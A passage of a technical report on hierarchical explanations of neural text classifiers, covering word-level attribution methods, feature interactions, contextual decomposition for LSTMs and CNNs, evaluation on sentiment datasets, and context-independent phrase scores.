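# Hierarchical explanations of neural text models: scoring phrases and clauses instead of single words

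## What does a score for each single word leave out?

A hierarchical explanation arranges a text in a tree, with single words at the bottom, phrases and clauses above them, and the whole text at the top. It gives each node a score for its part in one prediction of a text model. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out why trained neural networks give the outputs they do. The main early methods appeared between 2018 and 2020, and researchers tried them mostly on sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

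These methods grew out of dissatisfaction with word-level attribution, an older and still more common practice that gives each word a score for its part in one prediction. Negation is the usual example of its limits. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) take the sentence "the movie is fascinating", where "fascinating" pushes a model towards the positive label. If "not" is added before it, the part that matters most becomes the two-word phrase "not fascinating", which has no entry in a list of word scores. A phrase score treats such a group of words as one unit, and it need not equal the sum of the scores of the words inside.

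### The models

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. It first turns every word into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, then combines the vectors into a single vector for the whole text. From that vector it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, giving probabilities that add up to 1.

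The last step matters because some explanation methods work on logits and others on probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 0 in the logits means a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 means 88% and a lead of 4 means 98%. Going from 0 to 2 therefore raises the probability by 38 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 raises it by only 10.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text from left to right and updates a vector, called its state, at every word. Gates control the update. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers. One gate scales how much of the old state is kept, another how much of the new word enters, and a third how much of the state the network passes on. Each gate depends on both the current word and everything read so far, so an earlier "not" can change what a later "bad" does to the state. After the last word, the network computes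 the logits from the state. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) used those multiplications to build contextual decomposition, the first of the phrase-scoring methods this report covers. The paper's LSTM labelled 87.2% of film reviews correctly, against 83.2% for a logistic regression that only adds up one fixed weight per word. Adding up words is therefore enough for most reviews, and the case for a more elaborate method rests on the reviews where it fails.

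BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google, compares all the words of a text with one another at once, through a mechanism called attention, instead of keeping a running state. For each word, the network computes a weight for every word in the text and uses these weights to mix their vectors into a new vector for that word. Each layer makes several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. The version used in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A special marker in front of the text collects information in the same way, and the network computes the logits from its final vector. BERT first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding an output layer and training it further on the task. In the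 experiments of Chen and colleagues, BERT classified 92.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 84.2% for their LSTM. But after the first layer, every vector in BERT mixes information from several words, so it is harder to tell what each word contributed.

### Five ways of scoring a word

An invented model with a two-word vocabulary makes the word-level methods easy to compare. Suppose that its output is a single logit, positive for favourable texts and negative for unfavourable ones, with these values:

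- the empty text: 0
- "not": −0.5
- "bad": −2
- "not bad": +1.5

The task is to explain the +1.5.

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes or masks a word and records how far the output falls. Removing "bad" from "not bad" leaves "not", so "bad" scores 1.5 − (−0.5) = +2.0. Removing "not" leaves "bad", so "not" scores 1.5 − (−2) = +3.5. Both scores correctly measure the fall in output, but a reader who sees "bad" marked as strongly favourable will probably conclude that the model or the method is broken. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows the reverse case, in which occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score in "not interesting" because the phrase becomes less negative without it.

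The two occlusion scores also add up to 5.5, while removing both words at once changes the output by only 1.5. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) warn more generally that, with a non-linear network, the result depends heavily on the number of features removed together. Occlusion is still useful for finding errors. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words one at a time from film reviews to find those whose removal improved the prediction. Their top case was "revelatory" in the negatively labelled review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

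Gradient times input avoids deleting anything. The gradient tells how fast the output changes when the numbers in a word's vector change by a tiny amount; multiplying it by the vector itself and summing gives the word's score. To run this on the invented model one needs outputs between "absent" and "present". Let *a* be a dial for "not" and *b* a dial for "bad", each running from 0 to 1, and let the output be

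−0.5*a* − 2*b* + 4*ab*.

This formula reproduces all four values above. With both dials at 1, the gradient for "not" is −0.5 + 4 = 3.5 and for "bad" it is −2 + 4 = 2.0, the same as occlusion. The two methods agree because the formula is linear in each dial separately. Real networks are not linear in this way, and their gradients can be badly misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. An input on the flat part has a gradient of zero, and so a score of zero, even though it is the only reason the output is not 0.

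Their remedy is integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information (for text, usually vectors of zeros), and moves in a straight line to the real input. The score is the average gradient along the way times the distance travelled. In the invented model, both dials rise together from 0 to 1, so the average gradient is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 for "not" and −2 + 2 = 0 for "bad". The scores now add up to 1.5, which equals the change in the model's output from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for integrated gradients in general. Choosing a baseline is troublesome in practice. Murdoch and colleagues settled on a sequence of full stops after consulting the method's inventors, and still had to discard about 6% of their sample of Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

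LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and treats the model as a black box. It works in four steps:

1. Delete random subsets of the words, many times over.
2. Run the model on each of the damaged texts.
3. Give more weight to the texts that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, one coefficient per word, to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores.

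For "not bad" only four texts are possible. With equal weights, the best linear fit has a constant of −1, a coefficient of 1.5 for "not" and a coefficient of 0 for "bad", and it misses each of the four outputs by exactly 1. Giving more weight to the texts nearer the original moves the coefficients towards the occlusion values. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the user can at least take a large misfit as a warning.

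Word scores are enough for some purposes, such as spotting a classifier that relies on words unrelated to its task. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

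The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it a standard tool for explaining models. The method adds the words to an empty text one at a time, records how much each word changes the output, and averages each word's changes over all possible orders. "Not" and "bad" can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it contributes −0.5 and "bad" then contributes +2.0. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −2 and "not" then contributes +3.5. So "bad" gets (2.0 − 2)/2 = 0 and "not" gets (−0.5 + 3.5)/2 = 1.5.

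Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value with a uniqueness proof. They define an additive attribution as one that explains the output by a constant plus one number for each feature present. They show that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the numbers must sum to the actual output, absent features must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more (or the same) whatever else is present, its score must not fall. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because a sentence of 20 words has just over a million subsets. In practice, people sample or use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which is essentially LIME with a particular choice of weights.

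Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result for "not bad", but they can differ. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. These methods are still in use. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey since extended to papers from 2025, lists LIME, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values among the usual baselines for newer work.

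### The missing number

A person would first mention that "bad" is unfavourable by itself and that "not" reverses it, but none of the five methods shows these two facts. Shapley values score "bad" as irrelevant, and occlusion scores it as favourable.

The trouble is arithmetical, and a cleverer way of computing word scores would not remove it. The invented model has four outputs. A constant and one number per word make three numbers, and three numbers added together can match all four outputs only if the effect of the pair is the sum of the separate effects. It isn't. From the empty text, "not" alone moves the output by −0.5 and "bad" alone by −2, which makes −2.5, whereas the pair moves it by +1.5. The difference is the interaction:

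1.5 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 4.0.

The interaction is what remains of a group's effect after subtracting the separate effects of its parts. Jin and colleagues take this definition from game theory, where it measures how much more two groups of players produce together than separately. Chen and colleagues apply the same four-term difference within longer texts, but they use the predicted class's probability instead of the logit and average the difference over different choices of which neighbouring pieces of text are present.

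The five methods are less different than they looked. In the example, each word's score is the word's effect alone plus some share of the 4.0 interaction. Shapley values and integrated gradients give each word half, which gives −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 and −2 + 2 = 0. Occlusion gives the whole 4.0 to both words, and so counts it twice. LIME falls somewhere between, depending on its weights. Because all five methods score only single words, they mix the interaction into those scores, and a reader can no longer pick it out.

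A tree has a place for it. At the top stands "not bad" with +1.5. Two branches lead down from it, the left one to "not" with −0.5 and the right one to "bad" with −2. Reading upwards, two mildly and strongly unfavourable words join into a favourable phrase, and the jump of 4.0 at the join is the model's handling of negation. (Here the score of a node is simply the model's output on that group alone. That is the crudest choice available, and much of the later research consists of attempts to find a better one.)

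Murdoch and colleagues found the same pattern in a real LSTM, using the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a logistic regression weight in the 93rd percentile. But the four word-level methods they tried, including occlusion and integrated gradients, scored it as neutral or highly negative because it was inside a negative phrase. Adding word scores to get a score for "my favorite" cannot fix this, because the scores already include the effect of "used to be". Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

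Even a tree shows only some of the unbroken stretches of words in a text, and a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones. A 20-word text contains 210 such stretches, counting single words, and a tree that splits in two at every node shows 39 of them.

### Data for testing the scores

For a long time, researchers had little to compare phrase scores with. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) addressed this with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took sentences from film reviews together with their parse trees, the diagrams that show how a sentence divides grammatically. A word group that forms a unit in such a tree is a constituent. In "the plot is not very interesting", "the plot" and "very interesting" are constituents, but "plot is" is not. People labelled the sentiment of every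 constituent, 215,154 phrases in all, so a researcher can check whether a method's scores for "very interesting" and "not very interesting" agree with human readers' judgments. Most of the experiments use SST-2, the version with only two labels for whole sentences, which has 6,920 training and 1,821 test examples.

Four other datasets recur. None of them has sentiment labels for phrases.

- Yelp Polarity holds 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses, with four or five stars counting as positive and one or two as negative. At 160 words on average they are much longer than SST sentences.
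- IMDB, or Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all of them strongly for or against the film.
- TACRED asks for the relation between two entities in a sentence, for example that one person is another's sibling. Stanford counts 106,264 examples in it, each with one of 41 relations or the label "no relation", and now recommends considering a version with corrected labels.
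- MNLI gives a model two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BERT scored 86.7% on it in the original paper by Devlin and colleagues.

### Two common tests

The first test measures correlation with reference scores using the Pearson coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

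For words, the reference is a logistic regression with one fixed weight per word. If such a simple model predicts accurately, its weights are a fair guide to what each word generally contributes, and a good explanation of the neural network should roughly agree with them. On SST, Murdoch and colleagues measured correlations between word scores and these weights of 0.375 for gradient times input, 0.510 for occlusion and 0.724 for integrated gradients. On Yelp, they were 0.336, 0.358 and 0.471.

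To test a method on phrases, Jin and colleagues use it to score every constituent in the parse tree and correlate the scores with the human labels in SST. They kept the phrase labels out of the model's training, so the model had to learn from whole sentences what phrases contribute.

The second test, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), needs no reference at all. One ranks the words of a text by their scores, removes or masks the top *k* per cent, runs the model again and notes how far the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen. AOPC is the average fall over all test texts:

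AOPC(*k*) = average of [*p*(predicted class, full text) − *p*(predicted class, text without its top *k*% of words)].

If a model gives a review a 95% probability of being "positive" and 50% after the deletion, that review contributes 0.45. A higher score is better; the assumption is that removing the words a prediction depends on should lower its probability. Chen and colleagues report 0.464 for occlusion with BERT on SST, an average drop of 46 percentage points. They test a tree the same way, using only the single-word scores at its bottom level.

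*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) first applied the measure to heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image by their relevance to a classification. The original version, restated in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), disturbs the regions one after another, most relevant first, and averages the fall in the score over all the steps. The text version above stops at a single chosen percentage, so two AOPC figures are comparable only if *k* is the same.

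## How can a phrase's contribution be computed inside an LSTM?

Contextual decomposition (CD) runs a trained LSTM over a text and splits each number in its state into two parts, one from a chosen phrase alone and one from everything else. The two parts add up to the original state, so the prediction doesn't change. The phrase's part of the final state gives its score. Murdoch and colleagues designed the procedure around the equations of the standard LSTM.

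### The equations

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word: a cell state *c*, which works as its memory, and an output *h*, which it computes from the cell state. When it reads word number *t*, whose vector is *x*ₜ, it computes:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Vᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Vⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Vᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ)
- candidate: gₜ = tanh(Wᵍxₜ + Vᵍhₜ₋₁ + bᵍ)
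- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- output: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position. The matrices W and V hold learned weights. Each *b* is a bias, a learned constant added at every step regardless of the text. After the last word, number *n*, the network multiplies hₙ by another matrix W to get the logits.

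An earlier "not" affects a later "bad" mostly through the products in the cell-state equation. The input gate depends on hₜ₋₁, which encodes "not", and this gate multiplies the candidate, which encodes "bad".

### Cell decomposition, an earlier word score

*Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) had already used these equations to score single words. Murdoch and Szlam first measured how much tanh(c) changes when the LSTM reads a word. This score ignores later forget gates, which may erase most of what the word added to memory, and they found that it marked many unimportant words as important.

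Their better version, cell decomposition, writes the final cell state as a sum with one term for each word:

cₙ = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, where eⱼ = (fⱼ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₙ) ⊙ iⱼ ⊙ gⱼ.

Each term is what the word added to the memory, scaled down by every later forget gate. The network then takes tanh of the whole sum. To divide the result among the words, Murdoch and Szlam add the terms in reading order and credit each word with the change in tanh that its term causes. Multiplying that change by the final output gate and by W gives the word's contribution to a logit.

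To check the scores, they searched for phrases whose words consistently scored high, ranked them, and labelled each review by the highest-ranked phrase it contained. This crude classifier was right on 86.5% of Yelp reviews, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM itself and 65.0% for a phrase list built from gradients. On SST, the figures were 76.2%, 87.3% and 68.0% respectively. The first version of the score did slightly better on SST, at 77.4%, but worse on Yelp, at 81.2%. Accounting for forget gates seems to help mainly in long texts, where the LSTM has more steps in which to forget earlier words.

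Cell decomposition does not give usable phrase scores, though. The term for word *j* contains iⱼ and gⱼ, which both depend on all the earlier words through hⱼ₋₁. In "used to be my favorite", the term for "favorite" therefore includes the effect of "used to be" on the gates.

### Two parts for every state

CD keeps the influences separate from the start. For a chosen phrase, it writes both vectors as sums:

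hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ.

The β parts hold what the phrase contributes alone, and the γ parts hold every contribution that involves other words, even if the phrase is involved too. For example, if the chosen phrase is "my favorite" and "used to be" reverses the effect of "favorite", the reversal belongs in γ.

All four parts are zero before the first word. Updating them at each word is difficult for two reasons. σ and tanh are not linear, so applying them to each part separately and adding the results doesn't give the right total. The products of gates and states also mix the parts.

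### Dividing a tanh between its inputs

Suppose a unit computes the tanh of a sum to which the phrase contributes 1 and the rest of the text contributes −2. The output is tanh(−1) ≈ −0.762. How much of that output is due to the phrase?

If the phrase is added first, it moves the output from 0 to tanh(1) = 0.762. If it is added second, it moves the output from tanh(−2) = −0.964 to −0.762, a change of only 0.202. Cell decomposition could pick one order because words come in a sequence, but the phrase's part and the rest's part of a state have no natural order. CD therefore takes the average over all orders:

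- phrase: ½ (0.762 + 0.202) = 0.482
- rest: ½ (−0.964 − 1.523) = −1.244

The shares add up to −0.762, as they must. Murdoch and colleagues write L for this operation, so L(1) = 0.482 in the example. They call it a linearisation because it turns a function of a sum into a sum of shares. Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, state the same formula as a Shapley value. Computing this value takes little computation here because the "players" are the inputs to one unit, at most four, rather than the twenty or more words of a sentence.

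The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that the phrase's share depends on the rest. If the rest had contributed 0 instead of −2, the phrase would have received 0.762. The share of the rest, −1.244, is outside the range of tanh. The two shares are reasonable ways to divide the output, but the unit never computes them.

A gate has up to four inputs: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous output, the part from the rest of the text, and the bias. Four inputs can be ordered in 24 ways. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they used only the 6 orders in which the bias comes first, but gave no theoretical reason for this restriction. For a sigmoid gate, the bias's share must also include σ(0) = ½, or the shares would not add up to the gate's value.

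### Sorting the products

Once each gate is a sum of shares, one can multiply out the two products in the cell-state equation. CD assigns a resulting term to β if its factors all come from the phrase, or from the phrase and a bias. Terms with any factor from the rest of the text go to γ, as do terms made of two biases.

For the forget gate, while the current word is inside the phrase, this gives:

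- to β: [L(Wᶠxₜ) + L(Vᶠβₜ₋₁) + L(bᶠ)] ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁
- to γ: L(Vᶠγₜ₋₁) ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + fₜ ⊙ γᶜₜ₋₁

The product of the input gate and the candidate has sixteen terms because each factor is split into four shares. The table shows these terms for one position in the vectors, using invented numbers. The gate is 0.7, the candidate is 0.4, and the terms in bold go to β.

| Share of the input gate ↓ / of the candidate → | current word: 0.4 | phrase so far: 0.2 | rest: −0.3 | bias: 0.1 |
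|---|---|---|---|---|
| current word: 0.2 | **0.08** | **0.04** | −0.06 | **0.02** |
| phrase so far: 0.1 | **0.04** | **0.02** | −0.03 | **0.01** |
| rest: −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| bias: 0.5 | **0.20** | **0.10** | −0.15 | 0.05 |

The bold terms add up to 0.51 and the others to −0.23. Their sum is 0.28, which matches the LSTM's actual update of 0.7 × 0.4. So at this position the phrase raises the memory value by more than the actual update, and the surrounding words partly offset that increase.

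If the current word lies outside the phrase, its shares count as part of the rest, and the first row and first column go to γ. This also explains the exception for two biases. Before the phrase begins, every β is zero, so every term that could still go to β is zero except bias times bias. If that term counted towards β, the phrase would build up a score before the LSTM had read any of it.

The last step of each update divides tanh(cₜ) between βᶜₜ and γᶜₜ by the averaging rule and multiplies both shares by the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate whole because they found that splitting it did not improve the results. The phrase's final part therefore still contains a factor that depends on the entire text.

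After the last word, the logits equal Wβₙ + Wγₙ, and Wβₙ is the phrase's score. It can be read like a logistic regression coefficient, as an amount added to a class's logit. With two classes, Murdoch and colleagues subtract one class's score from the other's to get a single number.

A finer split than two parts could give a separate number for every combination of words, but the number of terms grows very quickly. Zhang and Nie tried to list the terms symbolically, leaving out the biases, and counted 1 after the first word, 12 after the second and 3,211 after the third. CD avoids this growth by adding up the terms at every step, but it needs a separate run for each phrase, so scoring all 210 stretches of a 20-word sentence takes 210 runs.

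When "my favorite" is the chosen phrase in "used to be my favorite", β stays at zero while the LSTM reads "used to be". When the LSTM reads "my" and "favorite", the products that involve only these two words and the biases are added to β. The products in which "used to be" acts on "favorite" through a gate are added to γ. A second run with "used to be" as the chosen phrase computes that phrase's own contribution, which is why the two scores have opposite signs.

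### The comparison of 2018

Murdoch and colleagues compared CD with four other methods. The first two columns below give the correlation between word scores and logistic regression weights. The last column covers long phrases whose sentiment is the opposite of the whole review's, such as opening praise for an actress in a review that then criticizes her.

| Method | Words, SST | Words, Yelp | Opposing phrases, SST |
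|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

In scoring single words, CD did only slightly better than integrated gradients on SST and came second to cell decomposition on Yelp. Murdoch and colleagues call this competitive, which seems fair, and the case for CD does not depend on its single-word results.

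The last column uses phrases from SST that make up between one third and two thirds of a review and have a human label opposite to the review's. A method that can separate a phrase from its surroundings should give the positive phrases higher scores than the negative ones. The figure is a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest amount, at any cut-off, by which the share of negative phrases scoring below it exceeds the share of positive phrases. For CD, this was 74 percentage points. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Cell decomposition gave higher scores to the negative phrases than to the positive ones.

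They ran a similar search on Yelp for phrases of up to five words containing a part with strong sentiment opposite to the whole phrase's, such as "used to be my favorite". They used a logistic regression on short word sequences to determine which phrases and parts counted as strong. CD's scores clearly separated the positive parts from the negative ones, while the other methods' scores for the two groups nearly coincided.

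These differences are large, but three of the four rival methods were not designed to score phrases. Integrated gradients, cell decomposition and gradient times input score only words, so Murdoch and colleagues summed the word scores in each phrase. Of the four, only occlusion can treat a phrase as a unit, and it scored 0.58 to CD's 0.74. The table also casts some doubt on the word test, because gradient times input and occlusion were among the weakest methods on words but came closest to CD on long phrases. Murdoch and colleagues take that as further evidence for CD, but it could equally mean that agreement with a logistic regression is a poor guide to how a method will handle phrases.

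Before the final multiplication by W, CD represents the phrase's part as a vector, βₙ, so one can compare the vectors of different phrases, which a method with one number per word does not allow. Murdoch and colleagues averaged each phrase's vectors over the dataset and looked up nearest neighbours. Those of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "very funny" included "surprisingly sweet". Murdoch and colleagues present these examples as anecdotal. They also used the scores to study how the LSTM handles negation.

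### A test with known answers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, reject both kinds of reference score. A logistic regression on single words ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use, so the two models may have good reason to disagree about a word. Human labels for phrases have a similar defect, because the people who gave them judged the phrase without its sentence. (For a method that is meant to score a phrase on its own, the second complaint seems weaker than the first.)

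They replaced sentiment analysis with arithmetic tasks, where the right answer is known. Each input was a series of random numbers, two of them marked. An LSTM with a single memory cell learned either to add the two marked numbers or to subtract the later one from the earlier. A good explanation should give the marked numbers scores that vary with their values and give the other numbers scores of zero. They trained 50 networks for each task and tested each network on 2,500 series.

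On addition, CD's scores had correlations above 99.9% with the numbers' values. On subtraction, the correlation should have been near 100% for the first number and near −100% for the second, but CD averaged −25.9% and −50.0%, with large variation between networks. Only about half of its total score fell on the two numbers that mattered. Occlusion also failed, with correlations of 99.0% and −69.0%. Gradient times input passed, as did one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

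Arras and colleagues suspect that saturation is the cause. When a gate is almost fully open or shut, its σ is nearly flat, and CD's division into shares may be inaccurate there. Subtraction, unlike addition, requires the LSTM to use its gates to remember which number came first, so the problem matters for language, where order also affects meaning.

Part of the failure may come from what CD is designed to measure. The second number counts as negative only because another marked number came before it, and CD assigns such interactions with the context to γ. A low score for the second number alone would therefore not be an error. This explanation works less well for the first number, which the network should count as positive whatever follows, but for which CD's average correlation still had the wrong sign.

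The same researchers found that CD did much better on real sentences. Using a five-class sentiment LSTM trained on SST, they deleted up to three words from each sentence, starting with the highest-scored. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and the best version of occlusion scores 100, CD scored 92 for loss of accuracy and gradient times input scored 66. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scored words first to see whether accuracy would recover, and CD scored only 36. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, extended the deletions to five words and again counted CD among the good candidates for finding the most influential words. So CD finds the words that support a prediction about as well as occlusion does, but is worse at finding those that oppose it. However, deleting single words cannot test CD's phrase scores.

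### Rules for other networks

The procedure above depends on the LSTM's equations, but the idea of carrying two parts through a network also applies to other architectures, and convolutional networks (CNNs) were the obvious next case. A CNN passes small sets of weights, called filters, along a text or across an image, so each filter responds to a few neighbouring items at a time. A function called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a region.

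Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, kept the LSTM rules almost unchanged. Their networks read a word letter by letter and predicted its grammatical features. For the Spanish "económicas", CD traced the label "feminine" to the *a* and "plural" to the *s*. They divided each ReLU by averaging over orders and put the bias's share into γ. To test CD, they added an artificial character to the training words. CD gave the character the highest score every time when it perfectly predicted the label, and a negligible score when it carried no information. They point out that the two parts add up exactly to the network's value, but that the division between them is approximate.

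Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) began with nearly the same rules in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*. Their tree-building algorithm needed scores for many kinds of network, but they found that the rules worked poorly on deeper CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed how the rules treat biases and ReLU, which gave the following set.

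- **Linear and convolutional layers.** Multiply β and γ by the weights W separately, then divide the bias *b* in proportion to the sizes of the results. The new β is Wβ + *b* · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|), and γ gets the remainder. If Wβ is 3, Wγ is −1 and the bias is 0.4, the phrase gets three quarters of the bias and ends up with 3.3, and the rest ends up with −0.9.
- **ReLU.** The new β is ReLU(β), as if the phrase were alone. The new γ is whatever is missing from the true output, ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).
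- **Max-pooling.** Find the position that the real network selects, using the full values, and take β and γ from that position.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random units during training. Treat β and γ in the same way, each on its own.

The ReLU rule is the bigger change. If the phrase contributes 1 and the rest −2, the output is 0. Averaging over orders gives the phrase 0.5 and the rest −0.5, while the new rule gives them 1 and −1 because it always adds the phrase first. This fits the aim of scoring the phrase alone, since the phrase's new part no longer depends on what the rest contributes to that unit. However, the rule gives a phrase 0 whenever its contribution to a unit is negative, even if the phrase lowers that unit's output. For example, if the phrase contributes −2 and the rest 5, the phrase lowers the output from 5 to 3, but the new rule gives it 0, where averaging would give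 it −1.

Singh and colleagues support the two changes with heat maps of a few photographs, which they judged by eye. Dividing the bias made the maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule prevented extremely large scores in parts of an image that should not have mattered. They report that the changes made little difference for their smaller models, including the LSTM trained on SST. These results therefore give someone who wants to explain a text classifier little reason to prefer the new rules to the old.

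They also compared CD with a simpler method, which blanks out everything in an image except the chosen patch and then runs the network. The same method produced the scores in the two-word tree for "not bad". Inside the CNN, the two methods gave similar results in the early layers and increasingly different results in the later ones. One difference is that CD keeps the rest of the image, which still affects, for example, which positions max-pooling selects.

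*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), a later review, repeats the rules for linear layers, ReLU and dropout. For σ and tanh it refers readers to the averaging of 2018, so an LSTM's gates are still handled by the original method. None of these rules covers attention, which BERT uses, and other researchers had to add rules for it.

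## Can a phrase be scored independently of its sentence?

CD is meant to score a phrase alone, but Jin and colleagues argued that its scores still depend on the surrounding sentence, which makes a tree harder to interpret. A tree should show what the model does when it joins two phrases. The interaction is the joined phrase's score minus the scores of its two parts. It measures the effect of joining them only if neither part's score already includes an effect of the other.

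Otherwise, the subtraction can give the wrong interaction, as it does for "not bad". In the invented two-word model, the interaction between the words is +4.0. Occlusion gives +1.5 to the phrase, +3.5 to "not" and +2.0 to "bad", so subtracting the word scores from the phrase score yields 1.5 − 3.5 − 2.0 = −4.0, which has the right size but the wrong sign. With Shapley values, the words score 1.5 and 0, and the subtraction yields exactly 0 because the two scores already include the whole interaction.

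Jin and colleagues therefore ask for two properties. Non-additivity means a phrase's score is not the sum of its words' scores. Taken literally, this would rule out correct scores for a model that only adds up word contributions, so it is best read as "need not be the sum". Context independence means a phrase keeps its score when the words around it change. If φ(p, x) is the score of phrase p in sentence x, then φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃) for any other sentence x̃ that contains p.

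The subtraction argument shows only that the scores for "not" and "bad" must each exclude the other word's contribution. Both scores could still depend on the rest of the sentence. Jin and colleagues go further and require context independence. Each phrase has a single score, but it eventually joins with every other word in the text as the tree is built, so its score has to exclude the contributions of all of them.

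Finding which words interact does not require context-independent scores. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, start from context-dependent scores and measure how much they change. In the two-word model, occlusion gives "bad" a score of +2.0 when "not" is present and −2.0 when it is absent, a change of 4.0. The score of "not" also changes by 4.0 when "bad" is removed. Ju and colleagues add the absolute values of the two changes to get 8.0. This total ranks pairs by interaction strength but does not show whether joining the words raised or lowered the output.

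### How the sentence gets into the scores

In CD, the context affects a phrase's score wherever a tanh or σ is divided between the phrase and the rest. In the earlier example, a phrase that contributed 1 to a tanh received a share of 0.482 when the rest contributed −2. If the rest contributes +2 instead, adding the phrase second moves the output only from 0.964 to 0.995, and the phrase's share falls to 0.396.

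The ReLU rule of Singh and colleagues removed this dependence, but their way of dividing each bias brings it back, because the phrase's share of the bias depends on how much the rest contributes. In their example, the phrase contributes 3 and the bias is 0.4. The phrase ends up with 3.3 if the rest contributes −1, but 3.1 if the rest contributes −9. The difference is small here, though it can recur at every layer. Jin and colleagues prove only that the dependence exists, so experiments are needed to measure its size.

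### Importance as an average

Their alternative is to let the context vary and take an average. Call the phrase p, the N words next to it its neighbourhood, and all the other words r. Let ĉ be a possible replacement for the neighbourhood, and let s be the model's logit. The *N-context independent importance* of p is

φ(p) = E[ s(p, ĉ, r) − s(mask, ĉ, r) ],

where E is the average over replacements ĉ, weighted by how likely each is to occur with p and r, and "mask" means that something neutral stands in place of the phrase. So the formula gives the average effect of masking the phrase over many plausible neighbourhoods.

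When N is large enough to cover the whole text, r disappears. The average then runs over all texts that contain the phrase:

φ(p) = E[ s(x) − s(x without p), given that x contains p ].

Jin and colleagues call this the context-independent importance of the phrase. In practice they used N = 10, which leaves most of the real words in place in a 40-word text, the longest they allowed from Yelp. The scores are therefore independent of the neighbouring words but only approximately independent of the whole sentence.

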